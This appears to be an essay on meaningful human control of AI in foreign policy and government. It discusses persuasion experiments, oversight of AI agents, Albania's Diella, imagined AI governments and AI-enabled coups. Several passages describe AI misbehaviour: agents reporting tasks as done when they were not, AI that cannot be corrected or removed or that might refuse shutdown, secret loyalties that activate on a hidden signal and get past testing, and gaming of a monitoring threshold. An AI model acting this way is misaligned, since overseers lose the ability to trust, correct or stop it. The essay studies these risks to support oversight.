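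Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims an AI can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up. A leader's sense that she would notice if an AI adviser were misleading her is therefore weak evidence that it isn't doing so.

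In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence relative to the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026. Among respondents from the first three experiments, whose conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

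The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about domestic policy, so we can't assume that a president would move by 13 points. She would know that her adviser was an AI, and she would have experts who could argue with it. Knowledge helped only modestly in the experiments, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The models also had instructions to persuade, which an honest government wouldn't give its adviser.

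Other differences make leaders more vulnerable. A president may consult the same system every day for years, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. She may also depend on the system for the facts she would need to argue against it. If she has to decide within an hour in a crisis, it hardly matters that the effect fades within months. A shift of 13 points would move someone from 45, slightly against a blockade, to 58, slightly in favour.

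We can't tell from these results how often an AI would change a leader's mind about war, but they are a reason to take precautions. An adviser could be limited to short replies, though these would also convey less useful information. A second system, or preferably a person, could argue the opposite case. The choice of supplier matters too, because companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Two governments in a dispute might even be taking advice from the same company.

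### A plan that works for reasons nobody understands

Even an AI adviser that never manipulates anyone might recommend a plan that no human understands. For example, a system might recommend that a president close two consulates, lower a tariff and move one ship, and predict that a rival will then withdraw its troops. She can't see why this should work, but the system has been right about all 20 similar crises so far.

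If the cases are independent, 20 successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a system that fails about one time in seven. Many of the cases would probably have to come from history or simulations, since a country faces few real crises. A system may do well on historical cases because it learned from accounts of how they ended, and a simulated rival may behave more predictably than a real one.

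A leader can also misread an excellent record. Suppose a system detects every real missile attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that real attacks happen on one day in 100,000. Over 100,000 days it would give about 10 false alarms and one real alarm. It would be right on 99.99% of days, yet when it sounded the alarm, the chance that missiles were coming would be only about one in eleven. A leader who knew only the 99.99% figure wouldn't understand what the system can do, so she wouldn't meet the tracing condition.

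Suppose instead that the president does know how often the system fails and in what conditions. Pilots rely on collision-avoidance systems with about this much understanding, and it seems to be enough for them. But a pilot knows what counts as success, and finds out within seconds whether the planes have missed each other. The president's plan may take years to succeed or fail, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded. For example, the rival's troops might leave because she has given up something her citizens would have wanted to keep.

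Leaders already depend on things they don't understand, such as nuclear physics, but a president can question physicists who do understand it, and one of them can satisfy the tracing condition. The president has no such expert to question if nobody understands why the plan should work. A record of reliability can satisfy the first half of tracing for a narrow task with a clear result, such as forecasting how much fuel a fleet will need. It doesn't seem enough for a decision to fight, because the dispute is partly about what would count as success.

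The president may also have to justify her decision to other people. Ashley Deeks argues in Erskine's report that a state that uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law, unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has some other legal defence. A good record might help to show that relying on the system was reasonable. But a soldier's family would want to know what the war was for, and "it has been right 20 times" explains only why the president believed the system.

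A leader could reduce the problem by asking the system for predictions along the way. If it forecasts that the rival will recall its ambassador within ten days of the consulates closing, and the ambassador stays, she can stop before moving the ship. She still wouldn't understand the plan, but she could learn that it was failing in time to change course.

Another option is for somebody else to do the understanding. Mitja Sienknecht introduced this idea in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) as "proxy responsibility", in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that can't bear it, such as a machine. Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes an AI oversight body within the process of deciding on force, which would create the conditions for attributing this responsibility to individuals.

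The proposal does more than assign blame if the oversight body can examine the system beforehand and forbid its use. Its members would then be well placed to meet the tracing condition. But if they only accepted responsibility afterwards, Sparrow's objection to blaming the commander would apply to them too, because they would answer for something they couldn't control. Proxy responsibility also suits automated self-defence better than advice, because somebody has to answer for the decision when a machine responds to a cyberattack by itself. A president who is advised by a machine still makes the decision herself, so the oversight body can take responsibility for letting her use the system but not for her decision to go to war.

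### Overseeing an agent for years

Much of strategy consists of small actions over a long time, and no single one may look like a decision about war. Baum and colleagues discuss this kind of delegation using the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each message, she would lose the benefit of having the secretary, and if she looked only at monthly totals, she would notice problems too late. They conclude that she should do most of her oversight before and after the secretary acts, although it should still consult her in certain situations.

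Beforehand, she writes a normative agenda, a structured statement of the conditions under which the agent may act for her. It has four kinds of content. The table gives invented examples for the secretary and for an agent that handles a country's routine contacts with a rival.

| Content | Secretary | Agent handling contacts with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes: what to pursue, and what comes first | Protect time for research, but put students before journalists | Avoid war first, then protect trade |
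| Authorisation boundaries: what it may and may not do | May decline meetings, may not share unpublished work | May arrange talks, may not threaten sanctions |
| Considerations: what to weigh where the rules run out | Mentorship, confidentiality | Promises to allies, the rival's fear of attack |
| Escalation triggers: when to ask a human | It has refused the same student twice in a month | Officials haven't met for 60 days |

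The agenda then goes through a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, the research leader writes it, perhaps testing a draft in simulation. In the action phase, the agent works within it. In the inspection phase, she reads what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. Some reviews might happen daily and others once or twice a year.

Suppose 9 of the secretary's 12 refusals in a week go to students, although each was sensible by itself. The research leader took it for granted that students should come first, so she never wrote it down. When she sees the nine refusals together, she realises that this priority matters to her and adds it to the agenda. The same could happen with confidentiality if the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a good reason to ask for it.

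Baum and colleagues identify four points at which the process can fail:

- **Specification:** the research leader leaves out something her role requires, such as supervising students.
- **Translation:** she writes it down, but the system can't turn it into something the agent can use.
- **Compliance:** the agent has usable instructions and doesn't follow them.
- **Inspection:** nobody properly reads what the agent did.

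The research leader is responsible for specification failures, and the provider is responsible for translation and compliance failures. Inspection failures may be her responsibility, if she was careless, or the provider's, if the records were unreadable. Knowing which kind of failure occurred is more useful than strict answerability's guarantee that somebody must answer, because each kind suggests a different repair. But the kind of failure may be difficult to identify. Baum and colleagues cite a study of working agents in which some reported finishing a task when they hadn't, so an inspector who reads only the agent's own reports could miss a compliance failure.

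The neglect of students has a close parallel in diplomacy. An agent might decline a rival's requests for low-level meetings because each concerns a minor subject or comes at a bad time. After a year, the two countries' officials no longer know each other, and nobody knows whom to call when a crisis comes. A trigger at 60 days without a meeting would have caught this, but only if somebody had already thought such meetings mattered. Unlike the research leader, who can apologise to her students and see them next week, a government that discovers its omission during a crisis may not get a chance to correct it.

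Inspection can also bring back the circularity problem. Baum and colleagues sensibly want the research leader to learn from the agent's behaviour which commitments she really has. But someone who spends years reading an agent's justifications may come to share its priorities, and each revision of the agenda would then look like her own idea. To guard against this, she could keep the first version and ask, perhaps once a year, whether the person who wrote it would have accepted the current one. In a government, she could also put the same question to somebody who has never worked with the agent.

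Using an agenda in a foreign ministry also goes beyond what Baum and colleagues claim for it, because many people with conflicting roles would share the oversight there.

### An adversary who adapts

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows a different method from medicine. In an advance care directive, people state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. In an advance control directive, commanders would authorise an autonomous system's future actions before it goes into use, while they have time to think and consult experts. Devitt intends this for systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as cyber defences; systems so slow that people lose concentration, such as those on long undersea patrols; and large groups of machines acting at once.

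Commanders would prepare by working with the system in exercises and simulations. They could slow down a simulated cyberattack to go through each decision, or speed up a months-long patrol to see how the vessel behaves. This is a good way to meet the tracing condition, because it lets commanders experience what the system does as well as giving them a description of it. The normative agenda relies more on learning after the system has started work. The two methods could be combined, with simulations to prepare the first agenda and regular inspections to correct it. Devitt offers the directive as a philosophical proposal and leaves the legal details for later, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

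The medical comparison has an important weakness, because an adversary may change plans after learning what a system will do, while an illness doesn't respond to a patient's directive. Suppose a coastal defence system alerts the minister whenever more than 10 foreign patrol boats enter disputed waters in a day. A rival that discovers this can send 9 boats a day for 30 days, making 270 visits without triggering an alert. Or it can send 11 a day until the minister has received 30 alerts and stopped reading them.

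Keeping the threshold secret would help, but not for long, because the rival can find it by trying different numbers. Secrecy may also weaken deterrence, which is why governments often want adversaries to know what will provoke a response. An advance directive could suit a public commitment, such as one to defend a particular harbour, because the government wants the rival to adapt by staying away.

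The normative agenda works better in a slow contest than in a fast one. An inspector who looked at the whole month would notice the 270 visits and could add a monthly limit to the daily one. But the rival may change its tactics again before the next inspection, and the agenda will always be somewhat out of date. If the situation can change within hours and the government reviews the agenda only monthly, most of what the agent does may rest on assumptions that no longer hold.

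Neither method is suitable for authorising a machine to start or widen a war, but both could work for limited defensive actions that people can reverse. A system might block a cyberattack or disconnect a damaged network by itself, but leave any retaliation to humans. Even this authority should expire after a fixed period, so that somebody has to consider whether it still makes sense. When the system meets a situation outside its instructions, it should hand the decision to people who know enough about the rival to make it. The ministry therefore has to keep employing such people even while the system does most of their work.

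## Government run largely by AI

A foreign ministry can take its diplomacy back from an AI agent if it still employs people who know its rival. If every ministry, the courts and the tax office relied on such agents, a government that wanted to stop using them might have nobody else to do the work. The tracking and tracing conditions would then have to apply to a system larger than any of the institutions meant to control it. No government has gone that far, although Albania has announced an AI minister and the United Arab Emirates has announced AI lawmaking.

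### What governments have actually handed over

Diella is a chatbot that began by helping Albanian citizens use the government's online portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted it to minister and promised that public tenders would become free of corruption. The German broadcaster DW described it as "officially a Cabinet minister".

Albania's Constitutional Court disagreed. Thirty-nine opposition MPs had asked it to strike down parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court rejected their request in October 2026 and published its reasoning a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet, and that Diella was a platform for processing procurement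 data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

The court did not decide whether the decrees were constitutional because it found no grounds on which it could review them. According to its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the decrees set no general rules, the members of parliament were not a party to any conflict between branches of government, and Diella was not an official whose eligibility a court could check. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) names two dissenting judges who would have struck the provisions down.

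Diella's documented work is mostly clerical. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a video message that cites about 20,000 interactions a day, in which citizens ask for a document in ordinary language and the software helps prepare it. The message presents procurement as a new task. A year after the promotion, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the procurement role was still in development and that prosecutors were looking into suspected bid-rigging at the agency that built the system. Rama has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and says in Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand.

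In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to write new laws and suggest changes to existing ones, and expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. Two months later the country's prime minister announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Neither plan gave AI the authority to enact laws.

A less publicised case in Brazil went further in one respect, because lawmakers relied on AI without knowing it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters that ChatGPT had drafted. The councillors kept all their formal powers, but the colleague who proposed the ordinance told them about the drafting only after it had become law.

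Diella's title is therefore weak evidence of how much power Albania has delegated. Better evidence would be how many tenders the software has ranked, how often officials have departed from its ranking, and whether they could explain why. The decrees make Rama responsible for the system, but that doesn't mean he understands it, and the same is true of a commander whom an army names as responsible in advance.

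### Three governments

Since existing cases involve so little delegation, we need imaginary ones to test the conditions on a whole government:

- **The despot:** a ruler runs the police, the courts and the tax office with AI. He understands the system well, and it does what he wants, which includes imprisoning his critics.
- **The faithful government:** the citizens of a small country hand lawmaking and administration to an AI system. It responds to their reasons for 30 years, but it controls its own servers, budget and police, and no human can correct or remove it.
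- **The cabinet:** elected ministers set goals, and AI systems pursue them by methods that none of the ministers understands.

The verdict on tracking depends on whether "reasons" means what moves people to act or what really counts in favour of acting.

| | Tracking, motivating reading | Tracking, normative reading | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Despot | Met for the despot's reasons | Not met | Met |
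| Faithful government | Met if it follows what citizens want | Met if it follows what they have good reason to want | Met by the founders, doubtful later |
| Cabinet | Met for the stated goals, perhaps not for what lies behind them | Probably not met | Not met by the ministers |

The despot is like the unlawful commander. His government is under meaningful human control on the motivating reading, and he is to blame for what it does. But it fails the tracking condition on the normative reading, because the system does not respond to a critic's innocence, which is a good reason not to imprison her.

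In the commander's case, an investigator can look to the army's laws and her superiors to determine whose reasons should have counted, but the despot has removed everyone who could overrule him. If we say that his subjects' reasons were the relevant ones, his system fails on the motivating reading too, but we then need a theory of who is entitled to govern, which the two conditions don't provide.

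The faithful government can't always satisfy both readings of the tracking condition. Suppose nearly everyone in a town wants houses on a flood plain, but the risk of drowning is a decisive reason against building there. A system that follows what people want will build the houses, while one that follows good reasons will refuse. The second system could overrule nearly the whole town and still meet the tracking condition on the normative reading. Refusing may be the right decision, but it would be odd to say that the residents are in control.

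At first, the founders meet the tracing condition because they understand what they are creating and know that people can blame them for it. Eighty years later they are all dead, and no living person meets the condition. An engineer might still understand the system perfectly, but nobody can rightly hold her responsible for what it does if she has no way to influence it.

Suppose the cabinet tells its AI systems to cut a hospital waiting list from 100,000 people to 80,000. The systems arrange treatment for 5,000 people and remove another 15,000 who didn't answer a letter within a week. The list meets the target, and the systems would have cut it further if the cabinet had asked for 70,000. They tracked the ministers' goal but not the reason for it, which was that sick people should be treated.

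Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn against counting people as in control when they are "holding very loose reins", as the ministers are. The ministers are responsible for relying on methods they don't understand, but they couldn't have predicted that the letters would go out.

### The kindly master

The faithful government seems the best of the three to live under, and it appears to meet both conditions while its founders are alive. Yet many people would say its citizens have lost control of their country. Philip Pettit's work on political freedom helps explain why.

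In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit discusses a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and nobody would stop him. The slave has to stay on good terms with the master and hope that his mood doesn't change. Pettit calls this condition domination. He holds that a person can be dominated without any interference, so freedom must mean more than not being interfered with.

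We can turn this into an argument about control:

1. A system can track people's reasons although they have no power to correct or remove it.
2. People in that position depend on the system continuing to respond to them.
3. People who merely depend on being heard are not in control.
4. So tracking people's reasons isn't enough to put them in control.

An account that treats tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions for meaningful human control can accept this conclusion. The argument matters more for anyone who uses the two conditions as a checklist and certifies any system that meets them.

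A defender of the two conditions can reasonably reply that citizens have reasons about who should govern them as well as about roads and taxes. If most of them came to think that the AI system should give up power, a system that tracked all their reasons would do so. Either the faithful government would step down when asked, so the citizens can remove it after all, or it would refuse, so it fails the tracking condition and the first premise has no example to support it.

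This reply works against a system that responds to every wish except the wish to be rid of it. But even if the kindly master would free any slave who asked, the slave would still be at his mercy, because his release would depend on the master's goodwill when he asked. Citizens are in the same position if they can remove their government only by asking it to leave.

The disagreement arises because the tracking test and Pettit's example involve different changes. To test tracking, we keep the system as it is and ask what it would do if people's reasons changed. In Pettit's example, we keep the slave's wishes as they are and ask what would happen if the master changed. A system can therefore pass the tracking test perfectly and still leave people helpless if the system itself later changes.

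This limitation comes from the theory of responsibility on which the account is based. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish guidance control from regulative control, which includes the power to make things go differently. In their example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right, which happens to be where her instructor wants to go. If she had tried to turn left, he would have taken over and turned right. Sally guided the car and is responsible for the turn, even though the car would have gone right whatever she did.

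This seems correct if we want to know whether to blame Sally for the turn. But someone planning a journey needs to know whether she can turn left. Citizens deciding whether to hand power to an AI system are in a similar position, because they are choosing how their country will make its future decisions. The faithful government is better than the instructor, since it would change course if they wanted it to, but they have no independent way to stop it if it no longer responds to their wishes.

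People who disagree with Pettit about freedom can still worry about this. If the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of permanently ceasing to respond to citizens, perhaps because of a faulty update, the chance of this happening is about 3% over 30 years and about 9.5% over 100 years. Citizens may suffer a few bad years if they can replace the system, but otherwise their descendants have to live with the result indefinitely.

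### A third condition

A third condition could cover what the kindly master's slave lacks:

*The people on whose behalf a system governs, or institutions that answer to them, can revise or withdraw its authority in time to prevent grave harm, by means that do not depend on the system's cooperation.*

The last clause makes the power secure. Pettit sets a similar requirement for democracy in *On the People's Terms* (2012), that popular control over a government must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. According to Radio Nacional, the Albanian court asked for a more limited version, in which it must be possible to suspend an AI system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised the data. This wouldn't cover the hospital example, where the data were accurate but the method was wrong.

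The condition applies to a system's authority rather than to each of its actions. For example, a commander can't recall an artillery shell after firing it, but she can stop firing, and her superiors can take the gun away.

A legal right to withdraw an AI system isn't enough if the government can't manage without the system. Suppose software makes 100,000 benefit decisions a day, work that once took 5,000 caseworkers making 20 decisions each. The agency has kept 250 of them. If it switches the software off, they can make 5,000 decisions a day, and after ten days 950,000 people will be waiting. A minister who knows this will probably leave the software on, even after learning that it makes serious mistakes. An army can manage without a faulty drone, but a government would have to deliberately preserve its ability to work without the software. The agency might keep more caseworkers, buy a second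 system from another supplier, or practice by switching the software off in one region at a time.

Some delegations are deliberately hard to undo. Many countries prevent ministers from overruling the central bank, because ministers might cut interest rates to win an election. The same reasoning could support an AI system that sets rates independently of the government of the day. But legislators can still change the central bank's mandate, or abolish the bank, through a slower procedure. The third condition permits delay and high thresholds as long as somebody can complete the procedure without the system's help.

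Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) raises a more fundamental difficulty for the idea of secure power. If enough people join together, they can overpower anyone, so everybody is always at the mercy of some possible group and no power is completely secure, however good the institutions are. Citizens who can switch off an AI government likewise depend on the technicians who would do it, and on soldiers not stopping the technicians.

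That seems true, but some arrangements are still much more secure than others. A switch that works if any one of several independent teams is willing to use it is safer than one that works only if the system lets a single engineer into the building. A better question may therefore be how many people would have to fail or conspire before citizens lost the power to withdraw the system.

It is debatable whether secure power is a condition of control or only a sensible precaution. For a single task, it is plausibly only a precaution, since someone with a loyal and competent assistant seems to control the assistant's work today, whatever might happen next year. But a government makes decisions that bind people for decades, and someone who can direct it only while it consents has at most a temporary influence. The longer the delegation lasts and the more it covers, the stronger the case for treating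 secure power as a condition of control.

### Why the share of the work matters less than it seems

The account of meaningful human control doesn't require calculating humans' share of the work, so if software drafts 95% of a country's legislation, it doesn't follow that humans have only 5% of the control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say their tracking condition applies however many layers of software separate a person from the effects. They also think someone can make a substantial causal contribution and still lack control, for example because they don't appreciate what the system can do.

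Two hypothetical countries each pass a 100-page budget law. In the first, software drafts 95 pages to carry out what parliament has decided, and would have written something else if parliament had decided differently. In the second, humans write 95 pages about forms and deadlines, and software chooses the tax rates on the other five. Humans write far more of the law in the second country but have far less control over the budget.

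Often there is no correct way to divide the contributions. Suppose a builder gets a permit only if both an official and a risk model approve the plans. The permit depends entirely on each approval, so saying that each contributed half would be arbitrary. We can still ask whether each would have refused a dangerous building.

The approach is less helpful when several people influence a system to different degrees. Suppose a finance minister decides that schools should get another £100 million, but the system adds only £10 million to their budget. An engineer at the supplier then changes a default setting, and the schools' budget changes by £60 million. The system responds to both people, so a yes-or-no test of whether it responds would miss that the engineer has much more influence. An auditor could compare the size of the two responses, but the account gives no minimum for the response to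 the minister.

The share of the work also matters for the third condition. Two benefit agencies might do equally well on every tracking test, but if one has kept 5,000 caseworkers and the other 250, only the first could manage without its software. A court that has to split compensation between a ministry and its supplier will also need some measure of each one's share, which tracking and tracing don't provide.

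### Control and legitimacy

The despot satisfies a version of the third condition because he can switch off his system whenever he likes. His subjects object to its legitimacy, since they can't switch it off and nobody asked them whether they wanted it. Legitimacy is roughly a government's right to make decisions that bind people.

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, discusses how algorithms affect legitimacy in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise how officials collect data, analyse it and make decisions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

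1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can take part and understand.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapts the argument from David Estlund's work on rule by experts. Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone gives them the right to rule, because others could reasonably refuse to accept them as authorities. Danaher applies this reasoning to algorithms that make better decisions than humans for reasons that humans can't follow. He separates this concern about opacity from the concern about hiddenness, that governments collect people's data without their knowledge or consent.

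He considers several remedies and doubts that any will be enough. Refusing to use the algorithms would mean giving up their benefits. Human reviewers may not understand the systems they review. People might use technology to improve their own understanding, or form partnerships with AI systems, but they could then depend on something else they don't understand.

Danaher's participation requirement is much more demanding than the tracing condition. A tax system can meet the tracing condition through a single engineer, even if millions of taxpayers don't know how it works. Participation also protects citizens in general by letting them influence a decision before anyone is harmed, whereas tracing helps victims find someone to answer for a harm.

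Critics could reply that few voters today understand how their tax laws are made. That doesn't defeat Danaher's premise if we take it to mean that people must be *able* to find out. A voter who doesn't read tax law can rely on journalists and opposition politicians who do to tell her if they find something outrageous. If nobody she relies on can follow a decision, she loses this protection, even though she knows no less than before.

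Others reject the first premise. If a government is legitimate simply because it produces good outcomes, the faithful government may be entirely legitimate even though nobody controls it. Voters chose the cabinet and can dismiss it, but the cabinet doesn't control the systems that emptied the waiting list. On Danaher's view, its legitimacy also suffers, because voters can't follow what their government is doing in their name. The despot has control without legitimacy on almost any view.

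### Losing control one decision at a time

The examples of the three imaginary governments do not cover how a society would reach that position. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

Institutions serve people partly because of elections and laws, the argument goes, but also because states have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that treated its citizens too badly risked losing what it needed from them. If AI systems do most of this work, the state has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and ministries that keep humans in the process may also fall behind those that don't, so each has an incentive to hand a little more of the work to AI.

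If taxes on wages provide 60% of a state's revenue, a long general strike would be ruinous, and ministers will try to avoid one. If AI companies later provide 90% of the revenue and wages only 5%, the same strike would cost the state very little, even if the constitution has not changed.

The tracking condition can miss this if we apply it to one system at a time. The transport ministry's software may follow the transport minister's reasons, and the tax authority's software may follow the finance minister's. Both systems then meet the condition on its motivating reading. But the ministers may be paying less attention to citizens every year, so the state responds less to the people it governs. We would have to test the entire socio-technical system, including the ministers, by asking whether policy would change if citizens' reasons did. Political scientists already compare public opinion with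 later policy, but they can't rerun a country's history with a different public the way an office can rerun a claim.

Tracing has a similar weakness, because nobody may understand how the systems interact even if someone understands each one. Kulveit and colleagues stress that losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, if citizens lose their economic importance, companies that profit from AI may have more influence over politicians than voters do, and can then obtain laws that speed up the process.

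The third condition identifies the danger better, because the ability to withdraw AI systems can decay while the right to do so remains. Voters might elect a party that promises to replace these systems, and the new ministers might then find that nobody knows how to run the tax office without them. The Albanian court declared that a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, as quoted in 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). This is a sensible rule about who holds a power in law, but it can't stop an official from approving whatever the software recommends until she no longer has the skill to do anything else.

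*Gradual Disempowerment* forecasts how institutions will behave, and there is evidence for and against its forecast. States that live on oil revenue and need little from taxpayers are often undemocratic, which supports it. Norway, however, has a great deal of oil revenue and is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found oil, so strong institutions can apparently outlast a state's financial need for its citizens. But Norwegians still run Norway's ministries, police and army, and nobody knows whether its institutions would survive if AI did that work instead.

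### When someone takes control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that there is a quicker route, in which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. People who wanted to seize power have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but advanced AI could replace them.

They identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that systems throughout the government appear to serve it until they receive a signal. Or a few people could have exclusive access to powerful systems for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

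A successful coup of this kind could satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions. The systems would follow the plotter's motivating reasons exactly, and the plotter would understand what they could do and know that people would hold him responsible. As with the despot, the state would still be under human control, but the wrong person would have that control. On the normative reading, the systems fail the tracking condition because they don't respond to the reasons against overthrowing a lawful government, but a designer can't tell from this whose orders the systems should obey.

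A partial solution is to make a system track the reasons that come with an office, within the limits of the law, instead of the wishes of whoever gives the orders. A president could then direct the army's AI systems to defend a border but not to arrest members of parliament. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups. Such refusals make the systems less responsive to the president but more responsive to the constitution, so they need not reduce human control overall. However, somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a coup, and a president and a court may disagree about exactly that.

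The ability to refuse orders is different from the ability to refuse to be switched off, though an obvious worry is that an AI system that can refuse a president might also refuse a shutdown. A soldier who won't fire on parliament can still be discharged from the army, and we would likewise want an AI system to be able to refuse such an order while people can still switch it off.

Secret loyalties are harder to deal with because they defeat the tests for tracking. A system might behave perfectly in 10,000 trials and obey the plotter only after a signal that no tester thought to try. As with the husky in the snow, testers could easily check for the signal if they knew about it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how developers trained the system and who had access to it, as well as what it does.

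Coups also complicate the third condition, because whoever can suspend a government's AI systems can use that power to paralyse the state. Suppose three bodies could hold this power: parliament, the supreme court and the national auditor. Assume a plotter has a 10% chance of controlling each body, independently of the others. The table compares four rules for suspending the systems.

| Who can suspend the systems | Chance that the plotter can suspend them wrongly | Chance that the plotter can block a justified suspension |
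|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two bodies to agree on a suspension looks like a good compromise. A country that could run safely without its AI systems for a few weeks might prefer to let any one body suspend them, since a wrongful suspension would do limited harm. The power to redirect the systems should be harder to obtain, because a plotter would find it much more useful than the power to turn them off.

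These figures hold only if the three bodies are independent. If the same AI model advised parliament, the court and the auditor, one hidden instruction could compromise all three. If the chance of that were 10%, the plotter would have a 10% chance of success under every rule in the table.
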